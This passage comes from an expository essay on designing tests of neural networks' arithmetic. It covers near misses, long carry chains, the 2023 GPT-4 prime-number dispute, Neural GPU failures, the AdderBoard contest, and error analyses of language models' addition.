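Gardner and colleagues distinguish contrast sets from adversarial examples, which change an input so that the model's answer changes but the right answer does not. Adversarial examples are closer to invariance tests, except that they are made by searching for changes that fool a particular model. Gardner and colleagues wrote their changes without testing them on a model, so that the set would not reflect that model's quirks.

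They also relied on experts to write the changes, which took roughly a week's work for 1,000 items. Automating this is hard for language, because a program that reliably changes the right answer usually has to be able to do the task already. For arithmetic, however, a few lines of ordinary code can generate a million near misses and work out the right response to each.

Gardner and colleagues say that contrast sets have only negative predictive power. A failure shows that the model's boundary is in the wrong place, but a pass can't confirm that the boundary is correct, because no set includes every nearby input.

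### How many examples single out a rule

Goldman and Kearns (1992), in *On the Complexity of Teaching*, measure how the number of examples needed to identify a rule depends on its rivals. For each rule in a collection of yes-or-no rules, they count the fewest labelled examples that rule out all the others. The teaching dimension is the largest of these counts. Suppose there are 10,000 correct sums, and the possible rules are "accept all of them" and, for each sum, "accept all except this one". To teach "accept all", the teacher has to show all 10,000 sums, because each one eliminates only one rival. If "accept all" is removed from the collection, the teaching dimension falls from 10,000 to 1, because showing the one sum a rule rejects is enough to identify it. A short suite can therefore distinguish addition from a short list of rivals, but distinguishing it from every possible rival requires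 testing every input.

### The prime-number test of 2023

In 2023, a widely reported result suggested that GPT-4 had almost lost the ability to recognise prime numbers. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) compared its March and June versions in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* gives the original figures, a fall in accuracy from 97.6% to 2.4% on 500 prime numbers.

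All 500 numbers were prime, so a program that always answered "prime" would have scored 100%, and one that always answered "composite" would have scored 0%. In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) tested the models on 500 composite numbers between 1,000 and 20,000, each the product of two primes. They left out numbers with a factor below 30 so that a model couldn't succeed by looking at the last digit. The March version called almost everything prime, and the June version called almost everything composite. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that both versions were guessing and that only the default guess had changed.

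Chen and colleagues then revised their study to include 500 composites. GPT-4 scored 84.0% in March and 51.1% in June, when it called about 99% of all the numbers composite. This confirms that its default answer changed, but the March score looks much better than guessing.

The choice of composites may explain this. Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random from the same range, where about 95% of composites have a factor below 30 and about two thirds end in an even digit or a 5. A program that called numbers with those endings composite and all others prime would score about 84% on their test. The match with GPT-4's score doesn't prove that GPT-4 did this, but some of its answers also suggest it. In the examples that Chen and colleagues print, the March version correctly rejected 16450 and 9175, which are divisible by 2 and 5, but wrongly said that 4323 (3 × 1441) leaves a remainder when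 divided by 3.

The two teams also disagree about the model's written working. For 19997, the March version listed the primes up to 139 and wrote that none of them divided it. Chen and colleagues consider this correct reasoning. Narayanan and Kapoor object that the model never did the divisions, and say that printing each remainder would have been clear evidence that it had. They are right that a list of possible divisors proves little, especially when the answer is always "prime".

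Besides changing its default answer, the June version no longer wrote out its working when asked to, and its average reply shrank from 638 characters to about 4. In March, the instruction to work step by step had raised accuracy from 59.6% to 84.0%. But the original test could not have shown that the model had become worse at recognising primes, because it never checked whether the model could recognise a number that wasn't prime.

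### Computing a sum and missing a wrong one

Adding invalid items helps little if a network can reject them without doing the arithmetic. Bertolazzi and colleagues showed this with short word problems in which two single-digit numbers add up to a two-digit number. Each solution states the sum and then repeats the result in a sentence, such as "5 + 8 = 13. Thus, Jane has 13 apples." The researchers could put an error in the sum, the final sentence or both.

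Suppose a solution states the result of 5 + 8 twice. If only one of the two numbers is wrong, a network that accepts any solution whose numbers match will correctly reject it without knowing what 5 + 8 is. If both numbers are 16, the same network will wrongly accept the solution. Only the second kind of error distinguishes a network that has learned addition from one that only checks whether the numbers match.

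| Where the error is | Example | Qwen-2.5-1.5B, correct pairs |
|---|---|---|
| In the sum only | 5 + 8 = 16, so 13 apples | 60.5% |
| In the final sentence only | 5 + 8 = 13, so 16 apples | 59.0% |
| In both | 5 + 8 = 16, so 16 apples | 12.4% |

A model must judge both solutions in a pair correctly, so random guessing would get 25% of pairs right. Qwen-2.5-1.5B did worse than that on matching errors because it nearly always labeled the wrong solution valid. All four models in the study had significant difficulty with these errors, even though they scored 100% when computing the same sums themselves.

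Bertolazzi and colleagues traced the judgements to "consistency heads", parts of the network that respond strongly when the digits of the two numbers match. Changing the activity of six of these heads in Qwen-2.5-1.5B was enough to control whether it detected the errors. They also copied information from a late layer, where the model had already computed the right sum, into an early one, which raised its accuracy on matching errors by about 81 percentage points. So the model had the correct result but was not using it to check the solution.

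An evaluator who had given these models only computation tasks, on the same very easy sums, would have found nothing wrong.

### Designing a suite

Before writing any items, the evaluator should list the rival rules the network might have learned, because an item is useful only if at least one of them fails it. For addition, the list might include dropping carries, looking only a few columns ahead, checking only the last digit, and accepting any answer of the right size. The evaluator can then run each rival as an ordinary program on the finished suite to see which ones still pass. Writing the list before seeing the network's answers also keeps the suite from covering only one model's mistakes.

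Each near miss should change one thing, for the reason Winston gave. Changing 4999 + 5000 to 4999 + 5001 lengthens the carry chain without changing the number of digits in either operand. If the evaluator also made the operands longer, a failure could come from either change. Sometimes one edit unavoidably has several effects. Here the answer also gains a digit, so a control such as 5000 + 5000, which has the same answer but no long carry chain, helps to separate the effect of the chain from that of the extra digit.

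Exact labels matter more here than in most tests, because a near miss may differ from a valid item by a single unit. With very large numbers, a program that computes labels in 64-bit floating-point arithmetic may mark a wrong answer as right, so it should use exact integer arithmetic. The program should also recompute the label after every edit, because some edits leave a valid item valid. Swapping the digits of 44 gives 44 again, and swapping the digits of both numbers in 47 + 74 gives 74 + 47, which has the same sum.

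The prime-number test shows why a verification suite needs equal numbers of valid and invalid items. The balance should hold within each kind of near miss as well as overall. If all the long sums were valid and all the short ones invalid, a network could classify every item correctly from length alone. Pairing each invalid item with the valid one it came from prevents most such shortcuts.

Some kinds of near miss should be left out of training. Suppose the wrong answers in the training set are all off by one. Each is odd when the right answer is even and even when it is odd, so the network can reject them all by checking parity alone. Testing with new off-by-one errors won't reveal this shortcut, but an answer that is off by two will, because the shortcut accepts it. Evaluators of large language models usually can't control the training data, but they can leave some kinds of near miss out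 of the examples in the prompt.

Finally, the evaluator should report a separate score for each kind of item. A network that gets every easy sum right and every long carry chain wrong would score 90% on a suite of 900 easy sums and 100 long carry chains. Qwen-2.5-1.5B would average about 44% across the three kinds of error in the table above, but that average doesn't show how much worse it did when the wrong numbers matched.

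## Off-by-one errors and carries

If an adder gets one carry wrong and does everything else correctly, the digit that receives the carry is off by exactly one (counting 9 and 0 as neighbours), because a carry is always 0 or 1. For example, the adder writes 85 instead of 95 if it misses the carry in 47 + 48, and 95 instead of 85 if it adds an extra carry in 42 + 43.

A single wrong carry can change most of the digits in an answer. An adder that works from the right and misses the first carry in 4999 + 5001 writes 9990, which shares only its last digit with 10000 but differs from it by just 10. If the remaining steps follow correctly from the mistake, a single wrong carry makes the answer wrong by a power of ten, so subtracting the true sum from the answer is more informative than counting the wrong digits.

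### How rarely a carry travels

Whether a column carries depends mostly on its own two digits.

| Sum of the column's two digits | Share of random columns | Does it carry? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 8 | 45% | Never |
| 9 | 10% | Only if a carry comes in |
| 10 to 18 | 45% | Always |

In nine columns out of ten, the two digits alone determine whether the column carries. The exception is a column whose digits sum to 9, which carries only if it receives a carry from the right. A long carry chain therefore needs a column that carries, followed by a run of columns to its left that each sum to 9.

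In a ten-digit sum, a run of k such columns can sit in 11 − k places, and in each place it has a probability of 1 in 10^k. For 10,000 random sums, the expected number of runs is therefore

10,000 × (11 − k) / 10^k.

| Adjacent columns that all sum to 9 | Expected number in 10,000 random ten-digit sums |
|---|---|
| 2 | 900 |
| 3 | 80 |
| 4 | 7 |
| 5 | 0.6 |
| 6 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 0.000001 |

A carry must also enter the run from the right, which happens less than half the time. The expected number of carries that cross six columns is about 0.02. An evaluator would need roughly 500,000 random sums to expect one, but can write such a sum deliberately in a few seconds.

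### The Neural GPU

One early network shows what this rarity can hide. *Neural GPUs Learn Algorithms* (Kaiser and Sutskever, 2015) introduced a network that repeatedly applies the same few local operations to a whole row of symbols. The number of repetitions grows with the length of the input, so the network can in principle handle numbers of any length. Kaiser and Sutskever trained it on binary numbers of up to 20 bits, and it made no errors in addition or multiplication when tested on numbers of up to 2,000 bits. The best alternative they tried for addition got 88% of 100-bit sums right and none of the 200-bit ones.

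In binary, a column passes a carry along when exactly one of its two bits is 1, which happens half the time. The longest run of such columns in a random 2,000-bit sum is typically about ten. The test numbers were 100 times as long as the training numbers, but the longest carries were only a few columns longer.

Price, Zaremba and Sutskever tested long carries in *Extensions and Limitations of the Neural GPU* (2016). Their networks got more than 99% of random sums right when the numbers were much longer than in training. Even a 100-digit answer counted as wrong if one digit was wrong. But the networks failed when a carry had to travel far, typically beyond about 20 columns in binary. In decimal, most stopped working reliably after 6 columns.

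The two results are consistent, because a network that failed whenever a carry crossed four or more columns would still get about 99.6% of random 100-digit sums right. A 99% threshold at that length can only detect a network that also fails when a carry crosses three columns.

Adding long carries to the training data helped the networks, which then usually handled carries of length 20 but not of length 30. The training numbers had 20 digits, so no carry in them could cross more than 20 columns.

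Price and colleagues then trained a decimal adder 1,121 times, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the training data. For each network, they found the carry length at which it got half the sums wrong. In 94% of the networks, that length was between 7 and 9 digits. In another 5.5% it was at least 33 digits, with a maximum of 112, and almost none fell between the two groups. A rough extrapolation from the successful networks suggested that finding one that could carry across 1,000 digits would take about 200 million attempts.

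The clustering at 7 to 9 digits probably reflects the training data. A run of seven columns that sum to 9 appears about once in 700,000 random 20-digit sums, so the networks would have had few or no examples to learn from around that length.

A second failure was in multiplication. A network that multiplied random 100-digit numbers almost perfectly got 2 × 2 right, but gave a wrong answer when each 2 had 99 zeros in front of it. This is a failed invariance test, because leading zeros don't change a number. One network failed it on 38 of the 100 possible pairs of single digits. Price and colleagues note that averaging several networks would remove the problem, because networks trained with different seeds failed on different pairs. It would not help with long carries, because all the networks failed on those.

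### Ten edge cases beside 10,000 random sums

AdderBoard is a public contest to build the smallest transformer that can add two ten-digit numbers with at least 99% accuracy. It began when Dimitris Papailiopoulos gave the same task to two AI coding agents. Claude Code produced a network with 6,080 weights and Codex produced one with 1,644. Other entrants have since reduced the number of weights to 62 for trained networks and 10 for networks with weights set by hand.

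The contest's checking program runs 10,000 random sums and 10 edge cases, which include the longest possible carry chains. The written rules apply the 99% threshold only to the random sums, so a network could fail all ten edge cases and still qualify. Paradigm's *About the Addition Competition* describes a similar contest that pools all 10,010 problems and accepts any entry with at least 9,900 right. That allows 110 errors, so an entry could miss every edge case and 100 random sums and still be accepted.

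The two-column program from earlier would score about 96.4% on random ten-digit sums and fall below the threshold. A program that checks three columns to the right would score about 99.7% and pass, although its carry rule is wrong in the same way.

Most entries on the leaderboard score 100%, so they got the edge cases right if the score includes them. Two trained networks score 99.03% and 99.04%. Each made nearly 100 errors, and the published scores don't show whether any involved long carry chains. Even a perfect score doesn't show that a network handles every long chain. In a ten-digit sum, a carry that crosses five or more columns has 15 possible combinations of starting column and length. Random sums rarely include any of these, and ten edge cases can't cover them all.

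Long carries matter for training too. *MicroAdder* (Zarechnev, 2026) reports a trained network with 57 weights that got all 10,010 AdderBoard problems right. An earlier version, with 75 weights, learned to add in only about one training run in ten. Zarechnev then filled most of the early training data with carry-heavy sums and phased them out on a fixed schedule, and a 74-weight version learned in all three runs. Three runs are not many, and the schedule changed as well as the share of carries. But the result makes sense, because every number has ten digits, so the training data can include every possible carry chain. Price and colleagues, by contrast, tested carries longer than any in training.

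The alternative to testing more sums is to check the algorithm the network uses. Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024), in *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits*, argue that training often neglects rare edge cases. They trained a transformer to add n-digit numbers and verified its algorithm, including edge cases, until it had no known way to fail. This is much harder to do for a general language model than for a small network built for one task.

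### Close carries and misaligned numbers

Large language models make enough errors on long sums that researchers can sort the errors into types. Bie and colleagues asked each of their models to add 100 random pairs of numbers at every length from 1 to 100 digits and give only the answer. Most errors were of two types.

The first type involves close carries, columns whose total is exactly 9 or 10. The total includes any incoming carry, so every column in 4999 + 5000 totals 9, and every column in 4999 + 5001 totals 10. Bie and colleagues compare the model's answer with the true sum from left to right, the order in which the model writes, and stop at the first wrong digit. They count a close-carry error in two cases:

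- The digit is one too high, and the column to its right totals 9. The model has carried when it just shouldn't have.
- The digit is one too low, and the column to its right totals 10. The model has failed to carry when it just should have.

Answering 9000 to 4999 + 5001 is an error of this type. The thousands column totals 10 including the carry, so the correct answer, 10000, has a 1 in the ten-thousands place, where the model's answer has no digit.

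The second type is misalignment, in which the model adds the right numbers but shifts one of them left or right. For 555555 + 123456, shifting the first number one place left gives 5555550 + 123456 = 5679006. Bie and colleagues classify a wrong answer as a misalignment if at least its first six digits match those of the sum produced by some shift of up to ten places in either direction. There are 20 such shifts and about a million possible six-digit beginnings, so a random answer would match about 0.002% of the time.

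| Company | Model | Errors that are close-carry errors or misalignments |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.1 | 87.9% |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92.4% |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.4% |
| Google | Gemma 3 27B | 55.6% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5 | 62.9% |
| OpenAI | GPT-4o | 77.5% |

Most of Claude Opus 4.1's errors were close-carry errors, while most of GPT-5's and Gemini 2.5 Pro's were misalignments. Some models also produced runaway answers, which were at least 1.5 times as long as the true sum and occasionally thousands of digits long.

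Close-carry errors are far too common to be a coincidence. If every first wrong digit were off by one for reasons unrelated to carrying, only about one in ten would be next to a column with the right total by chance.

Misalignments seem to be related to how a model splits numbers into tokens. GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.1, which both appear to tokenize digits in groups of three, most often shifted a number by three places. The Gemini and Gemma models, which appear to tokenize digits one at a time, most often shifted it by one. GPT-5 was noticeably more accurate when the length of the numbers was a multiple of three, which leaves no shorter token at the end. The models with single-digit tokens made more misalignment errors overall, so longer tokens aren't necessarily worse.

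For close carries, Bie and colleagues propose a very simple model. Each time a language model reaches one, it makes an error with probability p, regardless of what happened at the others. The chance of getting a sum with n close carries right is then

(1 − p)^n.

About one column in five is a close carry, so a 75-digit sum has around 15. With p = 1%, the model would get about 86% of such sums right, and with p = 5%, only about 46%.

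To test this, they took sums with exactly 15 close carries and chose p to match each model's error rate. They then counted how many close carries each model got right before its first error. Under the formula, the chance of getting exactly i right and then failing is p(1 − p)^i. The counts often matched this prediction closely, especially for Gemma 3 27B. Several models were less likely than predicted to fail at the last close carry, which fits their generally higher accuracy on the rightmost digits.

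This is decent evidence that the errors are independent slips, but only for close carries that are separated from one another. A random 75-digit sum has about a 7% chance of containing even three adjacent columns that each sum to 9. The experiment therefore provides very little evidence about long chains, where several digits depend on the same distant column.

Newer models have replaced all of these. The ones Mohsenvand tested in October 2026 made errors only on sums of 300 or 1,000 digits. A random 1,000-digit sum contains about 190 close carries, so if the formula still held, a model that got nine out of ten such sums right would miss only about one close carry in 1,800. Random sums now produce few errors to classify, which is another reason to write difficult sums deliberately.

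### The carry as a noisy quantity

The formula (1 − p)^n describes how often close carries go wrong, but not why. In *The Shape of Addition*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested the language model Qwen3-4B on sums of three ten-digit numbers. To explain the errors, they propose that the model estimates a continuous quantity, the carry potential, and rounds it down, instead of working out the carry directly as a whole number.

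The carry potential of a column is

Φ = r₁/10 + r₂/100 + r₃/1000 + …,

where r₁ is the sum of the digits in the next column to the right, r₂ the sum in the column after that, and so on. The true carry is Φ rounded down to a whole number. For the thousands column of 4999 + 5001, Φ is 0.9 + 0.09 + 0.01 = 1.000, so the carry is 1. For 4999 + 5000, it is 0.9 + 0.09 + 0.009 = 0.999, so the carry is 0.

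When two numbers are added, the carry potential Φ is between 0.9 and 1 if the column to the right totals 9, and between 1 and 1.1 if it totals 10. The close carries of Bie and colleagues are therefore exactly the cases in which Φ is within 0.1 of the point where the carry changes.

Wen and colleagues assume that the model's estimate is Φ plus random noise, which follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The carry goes wrong when the noise pushes the estimate past a whole number. If δ is the part of Φ after the decimal point, the chance of this is

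Q(δ/σ) + Q((1 − δ)/σ),

where Q(z) is the chance that a standard bell-curve variable exceeds z. The first term covers missed carries and the second invented ones. With σ = 0.05, which is the value they found for Qwen3-4B, the chance of an error is practically zero at Φ = 1.5. It is about 2% at 0.9, 16% at 0.95 and 49% at 0.999.

The measured error rates followed this pattern, with high rates when Φ was near 1 or 2 and low rates halfway between. The formula accounted for about 80% of the variation. Of the 705 errors in the fifth digit of the answer, 93% were off by one. The noise grew with the number of addends, from 0.05 for three to 0.12 for four and 0.25 for five.

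Another experiment suggests that the carry is the weak step. Wen and colleagues trained small classifiers to read the column sum and the carry from the model's internal activity, then combined the two into a digit, which was right 86.7% of the time. Replacing the estimated column sum with the true one raised accuracy to 90.5%, but replacing the estimated carry with the true one raised it to 96.0%.

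Errors near whole numbers alone do not prove that the model holds a continuous quantity, because the program that looks only two columns ahead also fails only when Φ is very close to 1. But that program only misses carries, whereas Qwen3-4B both missed carries and added false ones, as noise would.

Multiplication gives some independent support. In long multiplication, carries can be much larger than 1, and they reached 30 in the data for *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable*. A network that guessed carries could be wrong by any amount. But the trained networks' remaining errors were almost always off by one, which suggests that the networks were getting a quantity slightly wrong. The paper points out, though, that a small error in how the network represents the digits would have the same effect.

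The explanations so far make different predictions about long carry chains. Suppose a column sums to 15 and receives no carry, and its own carry must cross several columns that each sum to 9. The table gives the chance that the digit just to the left of those columns is correct under each explanation, assuming, for illustration, that p is 2% for the independent slips.

| Columns the carry must cross | Looks only three columns ahead | Independent slips, p = 2% | Noisy carry potential, σ = 0.05 |
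|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 100% | 98% | 84% |
| 2 | 100% | 98% | 54% |
| 3 | 0% | 98% | 50% |
| 6 | 0% | 98% | 50% |

If a network has limited lookahead, its accuracy drops sharply once the carry chain is longer than that lookahead, as happened with most of the Neural GPUs that Price and colleagues trained. Independent digit errors hardly depend on the length of the chain, except that a longer chain has more digits that could be wrong. With a noisy carry potential, accuracy falls mostly over the first two columns of the chain, because 0.99 and 0.999999 are almost equally close to 1. Increasing the chain length one column at a time can distinguish these three causes, even when they produce similar scores on random sums.

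### When the carry stops early

Long chains are not always the hardest items. Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, tested three successive training stages of Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, an openly available language model. The test had 128 sums at each of three lengths: two, four and six digits. At every length, it contained

- 16 sums with no carry
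- 16 with one isolated carry
- 16 in which a carry passes through every column
- 16 "carry distractors", with digits that suggest carrying but no long chain
- 64 random sums, balanced by the number of carries.

Each model answered every sum twice, once giving only the result and once after step-by-step working. Dalton combined the two sets of answers and left out replies that had not finished within 2,048 tokens.

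All three models did best on the long chains (96.8% to 100% correct) and worst on the distractors (65.6% to 73.8%). They got nearly all two-digit sums of every kind right, so most of the distractor errors must have come from four- and six-digit sums.

A distractor might be a sum such as 4989 + 5001, which differs from 4999 + 5001 in one digit. The units carry, but the tens come to only 8 + 0 + 1 = 9, so the carry stops there and the answer is 9990. A network that had learned to answer a row of nines with a 1 followed by zeros would do well on the long carry chains but fail on this sum.

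The high score on long chains calls for caution because it may come from very few distinct sums. Only 98 of the 128 sums at each length are distinct, which is exactly what would result if two of the groups of 16 each consisted of one sum repeated 16 times. If the long chains were one of those groups, the models may have been answering little more than 99 + 1, 9999 + 1 and 999999 + 1. Dalton also searched the public data from the later stages of Olmo's training for the test sums and found only one four-digit sum, 9999 + 1 = 10000.

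The score also conflicts with the simplest version of the noisy carry potential. For the leading digit of 9999 + 1, Φ is exactly 1, and the formula gives an error rate of 50% however small the noise. Olmo did much better. It may have memorized these sums, or it may handle obvious rows of nines in a way the formula leaves out. Either way, a suite whose only long carry chains come from sums like 9999 + 1 tests very little.

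### Changing the carry inside the network

If a network uses a carry, changing the carry inside it should change only one digit of the answer. Dalton first trained probes, simple classifiers that read a quantity from a network's internal activity, to detect the carry into each column. At the end of the question, the probes were right 71% to 74% of the time, compared with 57% for always guessing the more common value, so information about the carry was present but not very clear.

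Dalton then tried to flip the carry in three ways.

- Pushing the activity along the direction that the probe had found had no more effect than pushing it in random directions.
- A learned procedure looked for a part of the activity that could be swapped between two sums to swap their carries. On 64 new pairs, this produced the predicted answer 1.6% of the time at the first training stage and 12.5% at the last.
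- Copying the activity at eight tokens from a sum with the opposite carry never produced the predicted answer in 64 attempts.

As Dalton says, these failures don't show that the model doesn't represent the carry. The carry could be spread over more tokens and layers than the experiments covered, or stored in a form that such methods can't isolate.

Wen and colleagues had more success with Qwen3-4B. They pushed its final-layer activity from the typical state for one carry towards the typical state for the next, and the output changed from 4 to 5. States close to the boundary needed a smaller push than states far from it, as their account predicts. But the two typical states differed in the output digit as well as the carry, and the push came just before the output, so it may simply have made the model more likely to write a 5.

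The clearest success comes from the small multiplication networks in *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable*. Replacing the activity at one position in an intermediate layer with activity from another problem made one middle digit follow that problem's carry in up to 84% of cases. When the two problems were closely matched, with the same column sum but different carries, replacing the activity in every layer worked 85% to 95% of the time. Using an average over unmatched problems worked only about 10% of the time, no better than picking a digit at random. Even with matching, the network might have stored the column's total, carry included, rather than the carry alone, because the two change together when the column sum stays the same.

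### Building matched pairs

Matching is just as useful in tests that look only at the answers. The following procedure produces carry near misses for numbers of any length:

1. Choose how many columns the carry should cross, and where the chain should start.
2. Fill the starting column with two digits that sum to 9, and make every column to its right sum to 8 or less, so that no carry comes in.
3. Fill the columns that the carry should cross with different pairs of digits that sum to 9, such as 7 + 2, 1 + 8 and 6 + 3. This avoids visible rows of nines.
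4. Make the next column sum to 8 or less, so that the chain ends there, and fill the rest at random.
5. Raise one digit in the starting column by one. The original sum and the new one form the pair.

Two more items make the pair more informative. One breaks the chain by lowering a digit in the middle of it, like Dalton's distractors. The other is an invariance test that uses different digits but keeps every column sum the same, so the answer doesn't change. For a chain that crosses three columns, a complete set might be:

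| Item | Sum | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| No carry | 2436174 + 5123825 | 7559999 |
| Carry crosses three columns | 2436174 + 5123826 | 7560000 |
| Carry stops in the tens | 2436164 + 5123826 | 7559990 |
| Different digits, same column sums | 3142567 + 4417433 | 7560000 |

The evaluator should count a pair as right only if both answers are right. A network that always carries through a run of nines and a network that never does each get exactly one sum right in every pair, so neither gets any pair right.

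A program that looks only three columns ahead gives 7550000 for the second sum in the table. This is a good item for a verification task because it has the right length and last digit, so a network that checks only those will accept it.

The suite needs the same number of pairs at every carry chain length. A network that gets all 100 pairs right at one length could still have a true failure rate of up to about 3% there, so showing near-perfect carrying requires many more pairs. When the length of the training numbers is known, the suite should also include chains too long to fit in them, because the Neural GPUs failed on such chains even after training on long carries.

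## Swapped digits, shifted digits and changed notation

Evaluators can also make near misses by moving digits instead of raising or lowering them. Some of these edits change the right answer. Others look just as drastic but leave the answer unchanged, so they test invariance. The table shows both kinds for 4172 + 385 = 4557.

| Edit | New sum | Right answer | Kind of item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap two digits within an operand | 4712 + 385 | 5097 | Near miss |
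| Reverse an operand | 2714 + 385 | 3099 | Near miss |
| Shift an operand one place left | 41720 + 385 | 42105 | Near miss |
| Swap the operands | 385 + 4172 | 4557 | Invariance test |
| Swap the two digits of one column between the operands | 4182 + 375 | 4557 | Invariance test |
| Pad an operand with zeros | 004172 + 385 | 4557 | Invariance test |
| Rename the digits 0 to 9 as a to j | ebhc + dif | effh | Invariance test |

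Shifting the digits imitates misalignments that language models produce on their own, and some Neural GPUs failed the zero-padding test. The two kinds of digit swap work well as a pair because the first should change the answer and the second should not, and only a network that tracks place value will get both right.

### What a digit swap does to a number

Swapping the digits of 63 gives 36, which is smaller by 27, or 3 × 9. In general, suppose the digit p stands in the 10^i place and the digit q in the 10^j place, with i greater than j. Swapping them changes the number by

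(q − p) × (10^i − 10^j).

The second bracket is a row of nines followed by j zeros, so the change is always a multiple of 9. Swapping the 1 and the 7 in 4172 changes it by (7 − 1) × (100 − 10) = 540, which is 60 × 9.

Casting out nines, an old check on arithmetic, doesn't catch swapped digits. It relies on the fact that a number and the sum of its digits leave the same remainder when divided by 9. In 4172 + 385 = 4557, the digits of the two numbers being added sum to 14 and 16, for a total of 30, which leaves 3. The digits of 4557 sum to 21, which also leaves 3, so the answer passes. The wrong answers 4575 and 5457 have the same digits, so they pass too. The check also misses shifted digits, because moving a number one place left adds nine times the number to it, which doesn't change the remainder.

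Remainders modulo 11 do better, because they change whenever two different adjacent digits are swapped. The swap changes the number by (q − p) × 9 × 10^j. Since 11 is prime and doesn't divide 9, 10 or the difference between two different digits, it can't divide this change. For example, 63 leaves a remainder of 8 and 36 leaves 3; 4172 leaves 3 and 4712 leaves 4. The remainder stays the same when the swapped digits are two places apart, because the number then changes by a multiple of 99, which is also a multiple of 11. Swapping the 4 and the 7 in 4172 gives 7142, which still leaves 3.

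In a verification task, 5547 is therefore harder to reject than 5457 as an answer to 4172 + 385. It passes both checks and has the right length and last digit, and only its size shows that it is wrong.

### Digits that change places during training

Some networks swap digits unprompted. In *Shattered Compositionality*, Zhao, Sharma and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers of about 10.6 million weights on several arithmetic tasks and tracked what they learned during training. One task was to sort four numbers of three or four digits each. Sorting only requires copying the numbers in a new order, yet the networks sometimes wrote numbers that were not in the question.

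These mixing errors were mainly of two types. In a swapping error, two numbers exchange their last digits, so 6589 and 6682 become 6582 and 6689. In a repeating error, one number's ending appears in both, as in 6582 and 6682. Sometimes the errors involved the last two digits instead of one.

To find the cause, Zhao and colleagues built test groups of four numbers that began with 1000 and ended with 9999, and varied the middle two.

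| Middle numbers | How their digits compare | Mixing errors |
|---|---|---|
| 6582, 6689 | Hundreds and units put them in the same order | 3.61% |
| 6589, 6682 | Hundreds and units put them in opposite orders | 6.63% |
| 6589, 7682 | Opposite orders, and the thousands digits differ | 3.61% |
| 6589, 6672 | Opposite orders, and the tens digits differ | 0% |

On ordinary test items, the error rate was 1.7%. Zhao and colleagues attribute the higher rate in the second group to competition between skills the network learned in parallel, one for each digit position. In an extreme version of this, a network would sort each column separately and turn 6589 and 6682 into the swapped pair. But it would also turn 6589 and 6672 into 6572 and 6689, which the trained networks never did.

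My-column-or-yours confusion of a different kind would fit all four groups better.

The network may find the next digit to copy by locating the digit it has just written. That method can't determine whether a 9 or a 2 should follow when both numbers have an 8 in the tens place, but it works when the tens digits differ. This is only a guess, but the groups that differ by a single digit make it possible to rule out the simpler explanation.

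Repeating errors faded as training went on, while swapping errors settled at about 6% in the second group.

The choice of training numbers mattered even more. When Zhao and colleagues drew them uniformly from 0 to 9999, a network sorted ordinary test items perfectly. But when all four numbers in an item shared their first three digits, it put the last digits in the right order only about 70% of the time. When an item had one number of each length from one to four digits, it was right less than 10% of the time. Only about one random item in 57,000 has this mix of lengths, so the ordinary test was very unlikely to reveal this failure.

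The networks that added four numbers learned the answer's digits in an unexpected order, from highest to lowest, though they didn't swap digits. This happened even when they wrote the answer backwards or read the operands backwards. Zhao and colleagues attribute the order to the training data. If the other three operands are random, knowing one operand's units digit doesn't help predict the units digit of the sum, but a large hundreds digit makes a large sum more likely. The networks learned this relationship first, and their early answers were close to the right total but wrong in the lower digits. For a network at this stage, a swap of the answer's last two digits should be much harder to detect than a swap of its first two.

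The networks still became accurate despite learning in this order. Those that added two numbers eventually answered 99.99% of problems correctly when every column carried, and 98.03% when the sum was within 2 of a multiple of 1,000.

### Three criteria for a rule

Yan, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Truly Grasp Addition?*, made invariance the main test of whether language models have learned to add. They generated 100,000 additions of two whole numbers below 2^64, which has 20 digits, and included every pair in both orders. A model that follows the rule, they argue, should meet three criteria:

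- Swapping the operands makes no difference.
- Renaming the digits makes no difference.
- Accuracy never rises as the numbers get longer.

With ordinary digits, 12 leading models got between 73.8% and 99.8% right. Yan and colleagues report that the models failed all three criteria, and conclude that the models match patterns instead of applying a rule.

Meeting all three criteria would prove little, because the program that looks only two columns to the right for a carry meets them. It makes the same mistakes in either order and in any alphabet, and its accuracy falls with length. The argument therefore depends entirely on what the failures mean.

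The length criterion is the least convincing. Many models got worse at four to six digits, better at eight to ten and then worse again, which Yan and colleagues take as a sign that the models use different tricks for different lengths. But tokenization can also produce a rebound, because a model that reads digits in groups can be more accurate on a longer sum, as GPT-5 is when the length is divisible by three.

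### One order right, the other wrong

Yan and colleagues report that some models broke the operand-order criterion in up to 20% of pairs. That sounds damning, but ordinary slips produce a similar figure. If a model gets 90% of sums right and its errors are independent, it gets exactly one of the two orders right in

2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18%

of pairs. In half of these, 9%, the first order is the right one.

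Yan and colleagues counted the pairs, out of 50,000, in which a model got A + B right and B + A wrong. If errors were independent, a model with accuracy p would produce about 50,000 × p(1 − p) such pairs. They asked each question ten times and used two thresholds for counting a pair, requiring this result in at least five of the ten trials or in all ten. They also varied the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses each token. The table shows the expected number, the count at temperature 0 with the lower threshold, and the count at temperature 0.7 with the higher one.

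| Model | Accuracy | Expected from independent errors | Temperature 0, at least five of ten | Temperature 0.7, all ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 33.0% | 11,000 | 11,918 | 1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 43.3% | 12,300 | 13,324 | 6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.0% | 7,100 | 7,442 | 151 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 79.6% | 8,100 | Not run | 1,771 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 96.1% | 1,900 | Not run | 25 |

The expected numbers are rough because each accuracy is an average over sums of very different lengths, but they are within 10% of the counts at temperature 0. Those large counts are therefore hardly evidence of anything except that the models made many mistakes.

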